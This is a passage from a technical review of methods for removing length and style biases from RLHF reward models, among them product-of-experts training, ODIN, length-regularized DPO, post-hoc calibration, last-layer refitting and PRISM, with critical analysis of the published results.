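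When Wang and colleagues reused the weights in other models, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights within a model family avoids recomputing the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

These results probably overstate what the method would achieve on unseen data. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the outcome, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength, so no benchmark in the experiment was fully held out. The closest competitor, SteerRM, which edits a reward model's activations, gained a similar 13.2 points when it also used pairs from RM-Bench.

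The choice of outside data also determines which pairs count as useful. OffsetBias is a set of preference pairs designed to reduce common biases in models that judge responses. Patterning gave these pairs more weight than average, while *DORM* reduced their weight from 0.16 to 0.06 during training. The methods differ in several ways, but a plausible reason for this difference is that patterning aimed at accuracy on pairs with misleading style and *DORM* at accuracy on general validation data.

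### Generating failures instead of finding them

A developer can also create new pairs that a reward model gets wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this with a method called REFORM in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. REFORM starts with the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, the opposite of JTT's selection. They chose these pairs because earlier work had found that low-loss examples strongly influence reward learning. The reward models of Singhal and colleagues also seemed to show this pattern.

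Starting from easy pairs also reduces the problem of wrong labels. In the 10,000-pair example, the accurate model's predictions match 7,400 labels, and only 200 of these (3%) are wrong.

For each selected pair, Pathmanathan and Huang generate a new response with a language model trained to give preferred responses. At each step, they favor whichever of the model's most likely next words the reward model scores lowest. If the finished response scores below the pair's original loser, the reward model has presumably made a mistake, and they add the new response to the training data as the winner over that loser. They also use a second language model, trained on reversed preferences, to generate bad responses that the reward model scores highly, and add these as losers. They then retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs.

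REFORM was tested on two datasets about helpfulness and safety by altering the responses in test pairs with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less with REFORM than with ordinary reward models, and accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed about the same. Only the padding test is directly about length, since the others mostly concern ways of emphasizing or disguising harmful words.

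The new labels depend on the language model still writing the intended kind of response when it is steered by reward scores. If a model trained to be helpful gives an evasive or confused answer when steered toward low scores, the reward model may be right to score that answer low, and REFORM would then wrongly train it to score the answer higher. Pathmanathan and Huang used two other language models to check whether the responses were still of the intended kind, and they suggest having people label the responses before training.

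## Training alongside a deliberately biased model

JTT uses a biased model only to choose which examples to repeat. Product-of-experts training combines the biased model's predictions with the main model's throughout training and computes the loss on the result. Learning a shortcut that the biased model already uses then lowers the loss very little, so training pushes the main model more toward other features. After training, the developer discards the biased model.

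### Product of experts in classification

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model on features that capture a known shortcut. For the sentence-contradiction task, these might be the number of words the two sentences share. They then freeze this model and train the main model on the product

combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

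rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two labels, and the bias-only model gives the correct one 80% and the main model gives it 60%. The combined probability is 86%, and the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.15, which leaves the main model less to learn from this example.

The justification splits each input into the biased features and everything else. If these two parts are independent once the label is known, probability theory gives

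P(label | input) ∝ P(label | everything else) · P(label | biased features) / P(label)

The bias-only model supplies the second factor, so the main model should learn the first. Clark and colleagues drop the division by P(label), partly because the classes in some of their datasets are equally common.

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) proposed the same method at about the same time. They show that an example has no effect on the main model if the bias-only model predicts its label perfectly, and its ordinary effect if the bias-only model gives every label equal probability. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train both models at once. The bias-only model has its own loss, which they don't use to update any parameters the two models share.

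The table compares ordinary training with product-of-experts training. Its third column gives scores on test sets where the shortcut is misleading or useless, and the fourth gives scores on data like the training set.

| Task | Shortcut | Shortcut unreliable | Ordinary data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence entailment | words the sentences share | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 | Clark and colleagues |
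| Reading comprehension | sentences resembling the question | 42.5 → 47.2 | 80.6 → 78.6 | Clark and colleagues |
| Fact checking | wording of the claim alone | 56.5 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 86.5 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |

The method helps, but not always more than weighting examples does. Clark and colleagues reached 69.2% on the entailment task by weighting each example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label.

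They also tested a case where the independence premise fails. They added a token to the start of each example, which matched the label 90% of the time in four fifths of the training data and was random in the rest. A second token, at the end, marked which of these two groups the example belonged to. The bias-only model received only the first token, so it was overconfident whenever that token was random. The main model also received the marker and learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction in those cases. As a result, the main model on its own had the opposite bias, giving the class suggested by the first token a probability of 22.5% when the correct figure was 33%.

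Their remedy multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a factor *g*(*x*) ≥ 0, which the main model learns for each input. This raised accuracy in that experiment from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for training on unbiased data. On some other tasks the factor shrank toward zero, which turned the method off. To prevent this, they added a penalty and tuned its strength on the test data.

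A bias-only model can also be so accurate that it harms the main model. He et al. tried one that uses the words in the two sentences but not their order, and it reached 66.1% accuracy on the ordinary entailment data. Training alongside it reduced a small main model's accuracy on the same data from 72.2% to 56.3%, while the much stronger BERT fell only from 84.5% to 82.1%. Word content is useful evidence for the real task, and the small model could not learn enough from other evidence to compensate.

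### Adding margins

A preference pair has two possible labels, "A won" and "B won". Let *m* be the main reward model's margin and *b* the bias expert's, both computed as the winner's score minus the loser's. The two models give the recorded outcome the probabilities σ(*m*) and σ(*b*). Multiplying and rescaling gives

σ(*m*)σ(*b*) / [ σ(*m*)σ(*b*) + σ(−*m*)σ(−*b*) ] = σ(*m* + *b*)

because σ(*z*)/σ(−*z*) = e^*z*. The loss is therefore

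loss = −log σ(*m* + *b*)

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the two margins added together. The division by P(label) drops out exactly here. The order of the responses is arbitrary, so each of them wins half the time.

The gradient with respect to *m* has size 1 − σ(*m* + *b*). The table shows this size for a bias expert that favors the longer response by a margin of 1.

| Main margin | Longer response won (*b* = 1) | Shorter response won (*b* = −1) | No bias expert |
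|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

At the start of training, when the main margin is 0, a bias-conflicting pair has 2.7 times the influence of a bias-aligned one. The method is thus a soft form of upweighting in which the bias expert's confidence sets the weight.

It differs from JTT in where training ends up. If annotators prefer response A with probability *p*, and both margins now mean A's score minus B's, the expected loss is lowest at

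*m* = log( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) − *b*

JTT shifts every comparison by the same amount, log λ, regardless of the first model's confidence, and the developer has to tune λ. Product-of-experts training subtracts the bias expert's margin, so the data determine the size of the correction. If the bias expert learned the annotators' preferences completely, the main model's margin would be zero everywhere, whereas JTT with a large λ could reverse correct rankings.

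In the Skywork pairs where only one response had a list, a bias expert whose only input is whether a response has a list would learn a margin of 0.64, the log-odds that the response with the list wins. The main model would then learn the annotators' preferences minus 0.64 for each response with a list. With a flexible model and unlimited data, giving equal total weight to the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs has the same effect, so a bias expert based on a single yes-or-no feature adds nothing to balancing. Unlike balancing, a bias expert can also handle features that vary by degree, such as length, without thresholds. Because it gives each response a score, it avoids the conflict between comparisons that thresholds cause.

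Several bias experts can be used together by adding their margins. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined two on the entailment task and improved results on both types of shortcut. Adding margins avoids the thousands of groups that group DRO would need for many features. But experts trained separately on overlapping features will overcorrect. If long responses always had lists and short ones never did, a length expert and a list expert would each learn a margin of 0.64, and the main model's margin would fall by 1.28.

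### When better answers are longer

The independence premise holds by construction in Waterbirds, because the probability of each background depended only on the bird's type. Among images of waterbirds, the background therefore gives no further information about the bird.

A preference label is much less informative, because knowing that response A won doesn't show how much better it was, or whether it was better at all. If better responses tend to be longer, length still carries information about quality after the label is known, so the premise fails. The bias expert then models part of the effect of quality as an effect of length.

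In the earlier example, annotators ignore lists, but the response with the list is usually the better one and wins 82% of pairs. A list-only expert therefore learns a margin of 1.52.

| Better response | Correct probability that it wins | Both models together | Main model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the list | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Has no list | 90% | 90% | 98% |

Together the two models are exactly right, but the developer discards the biased one. The remaining model penalizes lists, even though neither the annotators nor an ordinary reward model trained on enough data would have favored lists.

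Product-of-experts training works much better when annotators favour longer responses as well as better ones, and length is unrelated to quality. The bias expert then learns approximately the preference for length, and the main model learns approximately the quality. The method is therefore better suited to correcting biased labels than to correcting a correlation between length and quality in the responses.

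### A large expert and a small one

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the method directly to reward models. Their main expert was a 7-billion-parameter language model, and their bias expert was BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters. They added random noise to the bias expert's input instead of giving it the length directly. The noise should blur the meaning of a response but leave its length visible. They also used a higher learning rate for the bias expert to encourage it to learn simple patterns. They trained both experts together on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on a related dataset, then used only the main expert to train a policy with PPO.

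*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) had already used a bias expert without specifying which bias it should learn. The method trains a weak classifier in the ordinary way, on the assumption that it will find the shortcuts by itself, and then freezes it before training the main classifier. Shen and colleagues omit the freezing step.

They tested three main experts: BLOOMZ, LLaMA, and LLaMA fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. The lengths in the table are presumably in characters, since the policy could write at most 512 tokens.

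| Main expert | Correlation of reward with length, ordinary → product of experts | Starting model's length | After PPO, ordinary | After PPO, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 → 0.30 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 → 0.22 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 → 0.15 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The correlations fell by only 16% to 24%, but for Alpaca the increase in length during PPO shrank by more than half. Against the policy from ordinary PPO, the new policy won 57.5% of comparisons judged by people, 59.6% judged by GPT-4 and 61.4% judged by the AlpacaFarm evaluator, with ties counted as half a win.

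However, ordinary PPO was a weak baseline. The new policy won 57.5% of the human comparisons against it, but only 54.2% against the starting model, which had no preference training. Ordinary PPO had therefore probably made the model slightly worse, and much of the new policy's advantage over it may come from avoiding that decline.

In the ablation, the method improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. An ordinary BLOOMZ reward model agreed with 66.9% of held-out labels, and two versions of the method reached 67.1% and 67.5%. The row labels suggest that the better version lacked the input noise, but it is probably the full method, because the caption and text describe both the noise and the product of experts as improving accuracy.

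There is also a problem with the published formula. Shen and colleagues define the combined reward as

softmax( log *r*_main(*x*, *y*) + log *r*_bias(*x*, *y*) )

and put it into the Bradley–Terry loss. The derivation above adds the rewards themselves. Rewards can be negative, as several averages in their results are, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Taking logarithms also makes the result depend on the constant that one can add to all rewards, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. And if the softmax runs over the two responses, the combined rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1 and the model can never give the winner more than a 73% chance.

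The formula makes sense if *r* is each expert's probability that a response wins. The softmax then already yields σ(*m* + *b*), and the loss should be the negative logarithm of that value, without another logistic function. It is unclear which version produced the results.

### What the bias expert learned

Shen and colleagues call the small model a length expert, but their loss has no term for length. They also trained pairs of experts at four sizes, which makes it possible to check whether the name is accurate.

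| Size | Accuracy of bias expert | Accuracy of main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

A model that only compared lengths would be equally accurate at every size. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer response wins 58% of the time in a test set from the related dataset. The 560-million-parameter bias expert, the size used in the main experiments, has an accuracy close to that figure, so it may have relied mostly on length. The largest bias expert is well above 58% and must have learned a good deal about content. Discarding it would therefore lose some of what the pair of models had learned about quality.

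The small bias expert didn't capture all of the bias either. Shen and colleagues trained one Alpaca policy using only the bias expert's reward. A LLaMA main expert gave that policy a higher average score than the policy trained with the full method, 2.93 against 2.85 on one dataset and 3.85 against 3.43 on the other. But a separate reward model based on GPT-J scored it below the starting model on both datasets. So the main expert still rewarded much of what the bias expert rewarded.

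The loss permits this because it depends only on *m* + *b*, so adding any function *h*(*x*, *y*) to the main expert's score and subtracting it from the bias expert's leaves the loss unchanged. The two-stage method fixes how the score is divided between the two models by training the bias-only model first, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fix it by giving that model its own loss. Shen and colleagues optimize only the combined loss, so what each expert learns depends on model size, learning rate and noise.

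An arbitrary split does less harm in a classifier than in RLHF, because usually only the classifier's top-ranked class matters. Shifting the margin by 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to 52.5% and seldom changes a clear decision. In RLHF, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(*r*/β). With β = 0.05, raising one response's reward by 0.1 makes it 7.4 times more likely relative to the others. The policy can also move to responses unlike those in the data. If the main expert keeps a bonus of 0.001 per token, two responses that differ by 50 tokens get rewards only 0.05 apart, but a response that is 500 tokens longer gains 0.5. The part of *h* that depends only on the prompt is harmless, because it changes neither the ranking of that prompt's responses nor the best policy.

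### Separate scores for length and quality

To fix the division between the experts, one can tell the bias expert which feature to learn. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this for length. During training, the scores of ODIN's two output layers add up in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( [*r*_Q(*y*⁺) + *r*_L(*y*⁺)] − [*r*_Q(*y*⁻) + *r*_L(*y*⁻)] )

This is the same sum of margins as in a product of experts. Chen and colleagues note that separating two such components is impossible without supervision or further assumptions, and therefore add

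|corr(*r*_Q, length)| − corr(*r*_L, length)

which pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's toward one. Another penalty makes the weights of the two output layers orthogonal. Both penalties would vanish if the quality layer's weights were all zero, so Chen and colleagues fix the scale of the weights.

The training set had 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The longer response was preferred in 66% of the test pairs. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, a much larger drop than Shen and colleagues achieved with their unnamed bias, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

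| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality penalty | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

It is surprising that a gap of 37 points remains when the correlation is near zero. Noisy labels can cause such a gap even in an unbiased model, if better responses tend to be longer. But the penalty may also miss part of the bias. Chen and colleagues compute the correlation over each training batch, separately for winners and losers, so they mostly compare responses to different prompts, whereas preferences depend on differences between responses to the same prompt.

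A reward model's scores can be uncorrelated with length across all responses and still favor the longer response in every pair. Suppose the responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 0 and 1, and those to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score −0.5 and 0.5. Length and score don't correlate across the four responses, yet the longer response wins by a full point in each pair. This can happen because lowering all scores for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. Computing the correlation from the differences within pairs would fix this problem, which does not arise in ordinary classification.

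Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the resulting policies and compared the ratings at each average answer length, because GPT-4 may favor long answers. They trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN gave better results than the ordinary reward model with either algorithm, even though they used length penalties, reward clipping and more tuning with the ordinary model. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. However, Bu and colleagues found a loss in accuracy of about 4 points on WebGPT.

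### A fixed length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model that could be given two outputs. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start instead from a policy objective that subtracts α for every token. Following the usual derivation of DPO, they obtain

loss = −log σ( *m* + α(|*y*⁺| − |*y*⁻|) )

where *m* is the ordinary DPO margin and |*y*| the number of tokens. This is product-of-experts training with a bias expert that needs no training, because its score is simply α times the length. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer has a bias margin of 1, and its pair starts with the gradient weight of 0.27 from the earlier table. Park and colleagues describe the effect in similar terms, as a learning rate for each pair that rises when the winner is shorter.

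They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, preferred answers were only about 4 tokens longer than rejected ones on average (79.6 against 75.7), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers much closer in length to the starting model's. At the same β, the term had no statistically significant effect on how often GPT-4 chose the policy's answers over the dataset's preferred answers.

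Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if β is large, but a large β holds the whole policy near its starting point. Policies with a small β and a length term produced answers of the same length, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. The length term therefore limits length while leaving the policy free to change in other ways. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, while the model with the length term kept improving for two epochs.

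The developer has to choose α and cannot tell from the loss whether it matches the annotators' bias. If α is too large, the policy learns to write answers that are too short.

Park and colleagues also examined the implicit reward. On responses from the dataset, it had little or no correlation with length, and the correlation was negative when α was large. But on the policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward, with or without the length term. The loss controls how the policy scores responses in the data, and those scores are weak evidence of how it will score answers much longer than any in its training data.

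### Estimating the effect of length

A third party that has only a finished reward model can still try to subtract its bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the reward is the sum of a true reward and a term that depends only on length. They estimate the length term by averaging the rewards of responses with similar lengths, and subtract it:

corrected reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − average reward at length |*y*|

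A smoothed version uses local regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives more weight to responses of similar length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor and requires no preference labels.

On RewardBench, local regression raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 points for subtracting a fixed 0.001 per character. Individual results with the regression ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2, and strongly biased models gained most. Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to label preference data for DPO. The resulting policies had higher length-adjusted win rates in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tried.

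The calibration method explicitly assumes that the true margin averages zero whatever the two lengths are, so that longer responses are no better on average. This is a form of the independence that product-of-experts training needs, and it fails for the same reason. If quality and length each have variance 1 and are linearly related with a correlation of 0.8, a perfect model's average reward rises by 0.8 for each unit of length. Calibration would subtract this rise and turn a correct score into quality − 0.8 × length.

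Zhao and colleagues correct for length bias during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network whose only input is the length of a response and whose output is trained to correlate with the reward model's score. After that, training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The reward model minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus the size of its correlation with the small network's output, and the small network relearns whatever dependence on length remains.

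In the fitted curves, reward rose steeply with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly at the longest lengths. A fixed penalty per token would undercorrect the short responses and overcorrect the long ones. ODIN's penalty has a related weakness, because a score can have no linear correlation with length and still favor medium-length responses.

Zhao and colleagues tested reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. After correction, accuracy fell on pairs in which the longer response had won, rose on the others, and fell slightly overall. They attribute this to the removal of a shortcut, since always choosing the longer response would score 100% on pairs where the longer response had won. That is plausible, but losing real information about quality could produce the same pattern. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of eight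 answers or to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO, the answers became shorter and their length-adjusted win rates rose. The adjustment accounts for the judge's preference for longer answers, but it cannot show whether a particular prompt needed the longer answer.

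## Changing the representation or the last layer

Reweighting and product-of-experts training retrain the whole network. Other methods change the network's internal representation of a response, or only the weights that turn this representation into a score. Many of them rely on the assumption that a biased network also represents quality but gives it too little weight.

### Refitting the last layer

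In a typical image classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called the representation, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on backgrounds has failed to learn about birds or only gives the background too much weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested each on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

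| Training images whose background matches the bird | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the background was removed, even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognized birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Pretraining on a large image collection may have helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

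As a remedy, they kept the representation and replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set with equally large groups. They took this set from the validation data, and used a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the four benchmarks on which JTT was also tested.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Refitted last layer | Group DRO |
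|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Refitting can't recover a feature that the representation lacks. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half, and the vehicle was the core feature. A new last layer could still identify the vehicle well when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them. Refitting also reduced a preference for texture over shape less than full retraining did. It raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, whereas a network trained entirely on images without their original textures reached 81%.

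Later researchers found gains even when the data for the new layer seemed as unbalanced as the original training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that did not support its initial explanation for these gains. That explanation was that training squeezes the representations of each class toward a single point dominated by the common groups, and that refitting on fresh data then finds the boundary with the widest margin. In the experiments, the representations did not collapse within the usual training time, and the new layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

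Group balance explained the results much better. When Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common groups in both datasets, refitting gave significant gains only if the new data were better balanced than the old. Some earlier methods had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by making the classes equally large. Balancing classes would not work for preference pairs, whose two classes are already balanced. The contradiction task also has balanced classes, and ordinary training had higher worst-group accuracy on it than any refit without group labels.

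Hill and colleagues also examined automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to examples that the original network predicted poorly. On preference pairs, this method would resemble JTT restricted to the last layer and would have the same problem with wrong labels.

### The last layer of a reward model

A reward model usually has the same structure. If *h*(*x*, *y*) is its representation of a prompt and response, the score and the margin are

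*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*·*h*(*x*, *y*) + *b*

margin = *w*·( *h*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *h*(*x*, *y*⁻) )

The constant *b* cancels, so refitting the last layer means logistic regression on differences between representations. This is the linear model that Moya and colleagues analyzed, with *h* in place of φ, and their formula shows what kind of balance the data would need.

In the selected preference pairs, the longer response must win half the time, and length must be unrelated to quality. If only the first condition holds, correlation leakage could still give length a weight.

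RM-Bench meets this condition for its own styles, because it compares every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one. A developer could build training pairs in the same way, but would first have to specify the style features. The new layer would also learn to ignore formatting that helps the reader, since in such pairs formatting never makes a response better.

A linear layer must also be able to recover quality from the representation. RM-Bench's Normal split, which compares responses in the same style, is a rough counterpart to the images of birds on grey backgrounds. Removing only the 2024 Skywork model's preference for style should therefore raise its Hard score no further than its Normal score of about 75%, compared with about 94% in the bird experiment. Any further gain would have to come from weights that measure quality better or from a better representation.

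The amount of data could also be a constraint. The representation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, and a linear layer on top of it can usually fit about 8,000 pairs perfectly even if their labels are random. Refitting that layer on a small balanced set would therefore need strong regularization.

No published experiment appears to refit a reward model's last layer on group-balanced pairs. The closest is *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits only the last-layer weights *w*. The developer names the attributes, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and supplies labelled pairs from one dataset. On a new dataset, the method may use the responses, their representations and their original scores, but not the labels.

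Fein and colleagues tried a related correction. They trained linear probes to find the direction in the final representation that corresponds to a bias, and removed that direction. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, this too is only a change to the last layer:

*w*·( *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* ) = ( *w* − (*w*·*u*)*u* )·*h*

The correction for length made one Llama reward model more biased on RewardBench 2, which differed from the data used to find the direction. The correlation between the model's scores and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. In two other cases the change was not statistically significant. Removing a probe's direction makes the score uncorrelated with length only if the remaining weights are orthogonal to the covariance between the representation and length, and that covariance can change between datasets.

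### Penalizing dependence on a named attribute

Invariance methods penalize the reward model during training when its score depends on a chosen attribute. ODIN's correlation penalty is a simple example. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) instead penalizes information about the attribute in the difference between the two responses' representations, which suits a loss that depends only on differences. In its experiments, a weak penalty left the bias in place, a moderate one reduced it and gave the best RewardBench accuracy, and a strong one removed it but sharply lowered accuracy.

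PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, handles several attributes at once. They think of lengthening a response or changing its tone as transformations that should not affect the reward. In theory, one could compare two responses by averaging a similarity function, or kernel, over all such transformations of both. Because that average is intractable, PRISM measures the attributes directly and computes

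K = Σ α_j exp( −(a_j(*y*⁺) − a_j(*y*⁻))² / ω_j² )

Here a_j is the value of attribute *j*, ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls as the values move apart, and the weights α_j are learned and add up to 1. K is 1 if the two responses have identical attributes and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The full loss is

−log σ( margin − λ₁K ) + λ₂ Σ corr(*r*, a_j)²

where the correlations run over all responses in a training batch.

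The kernel term cannot correct a preference for longer responses by itself. K stays the same when the winner and loser are swapped, so a pair won by the longer response gets the same adjustment as one won by the shorter. A bias expert's margin changes sign under the same swap. The kernel term mainly requires a larger margin from pairs with similar attributes, and its effect is small. Ye and colleagues raised λ₁ from 0.01 to 0.1 during training and then lowered it to 0.06. At a margin of zero, even a λ₁ of 0.1 raises the influence of a perfectly matched pair by only 5%. Most of the correction for bias must therefore come from the correlation penalty.

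They measured length in characters and lexical diversity as the share of distinct words. GPT-4o rated other attributes from 0 to 10, including sycophancy, tone, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd choice because a reward model's scores should correlate with it. A strong penalty would train the model to ignore much of what it is supposed to measure.

Unlike the invariance assumption, a correlation penalty does not hold quality fixed, so it penalizes even a perfect reward model if better responses tend to be longer. If quality and length correlate at 0.8, the best linear score uncorrelated with length has a correlation of only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with quality.

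Ye and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on a mixture of about 800,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method and 84.7% for an ordinary reward model from the project that assembled the mixture. On RM-Bench, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the Skywork model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
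| Skywork, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

These results don't show that PRISM relies less on style. Its gap between Easy and Hard is 43.7 points, slightly larger than Skywork's, and its gain on Normal suggests that it is simply better at judging content. The models also had different training data. The published figures for PRISM are not quite consistent either. Its scores in the four subject areas average 73.1%, which differs from its average over the splits. The benchmark's weighting should make the two averages agree, as they do for Skywork.

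Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlate strongly with length. Both findings can be true, because Markdown formatting is not among the attributes they describe, and the penalty may have left a preference for it intact. Like ODIN's penalty, theirs can miss a length bias within pairs, because it compares responses to different prompts. They acknowledge that PRISM requires the developer to know the shortcuts in advance, and that having a language model rate every response can be expensive.

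### Recovering the variables behind a text

The methods so far act on whatever representation the network has learned. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues try to learn a representation that provably excludes the spurious feature. They assume that hidden variables, some spurious and some not, generate each text, and that the text contains enough information to recover all of them. The developer supplies a measured proxy for the spurious feature, such as length, and the method keeps only the hidden variables that are statistically independent of that proxy.

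Ng and colleagues prove that these variables can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, if the measurement takes at least two values and has a rich enough effect on the spurious variables. The proof guarantees that the recovered variables are independent of the measurement, which is different from being relevant to quality. If thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness depends on length and counts as spurious by definition, so the method would discard it even if recovery worked perfectly.

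A second theorem uses disagreement among annotators instead of the measurement. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and it identifies the variables that all annotators use. These are the core variables only if every annotator's reward depends on all the core variables and no spurious variable influences every annotator. Nobody has to name the spurious variables, but a length preference shared by all annotators would be treated as part of quality. The theorem also assumes a numerical reward from each annotator, whereas preference data contain only comparisons, often without a record of who made them.

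Ng and colleagues test only the version with a measured feature in their experiments. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few variables and reconstructs the text from them. A penalty keeps some of the variables independent of the measured feature. They then train a small reward model on those variables alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

In a test of sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varied this pattern in the test data. In a second test, the models judged whether shoe reviews were positive. In training, the positive reviews mentioned color and the negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

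| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The improvement is large, but 60% and 63% are not far above chance, and the models are small ones built on BERT and GPT-2. Removing the spurious variables also seems to account for only part of the gain. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, reached 55%. Dropping the spurious ones added 5 points, though it also cut a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

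### Aligning two domains

A developer can supply examples of the texts the reward model will have to score, instead of naming a feature. Wu and Choudhury (2025) do this in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* with a method called DIAL, which needs labelled pairs from a source domain, such as English questions and answers, and unlabelled responses from a target domain, such as the same kind of text in Korean.

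The reward model gets a second output, the critic, which learns to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' representations. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The language model trains to reduce it while a linear reward layer learns from the source pairs. Wu and Choudhury prove that, under a smoothness condition, the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the domains.

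Alignment raised the average accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 62.1% to 66.1% when the target was another language and from 67.1% to 70.3% when it was informal internet text. In a third test, the model learned from short fragments of student arguments and then scored full essays. Alignment raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler method that also trained the model to reproduce the preferred responses reached 0.562, so alignment had no clear advantage for this change in length.

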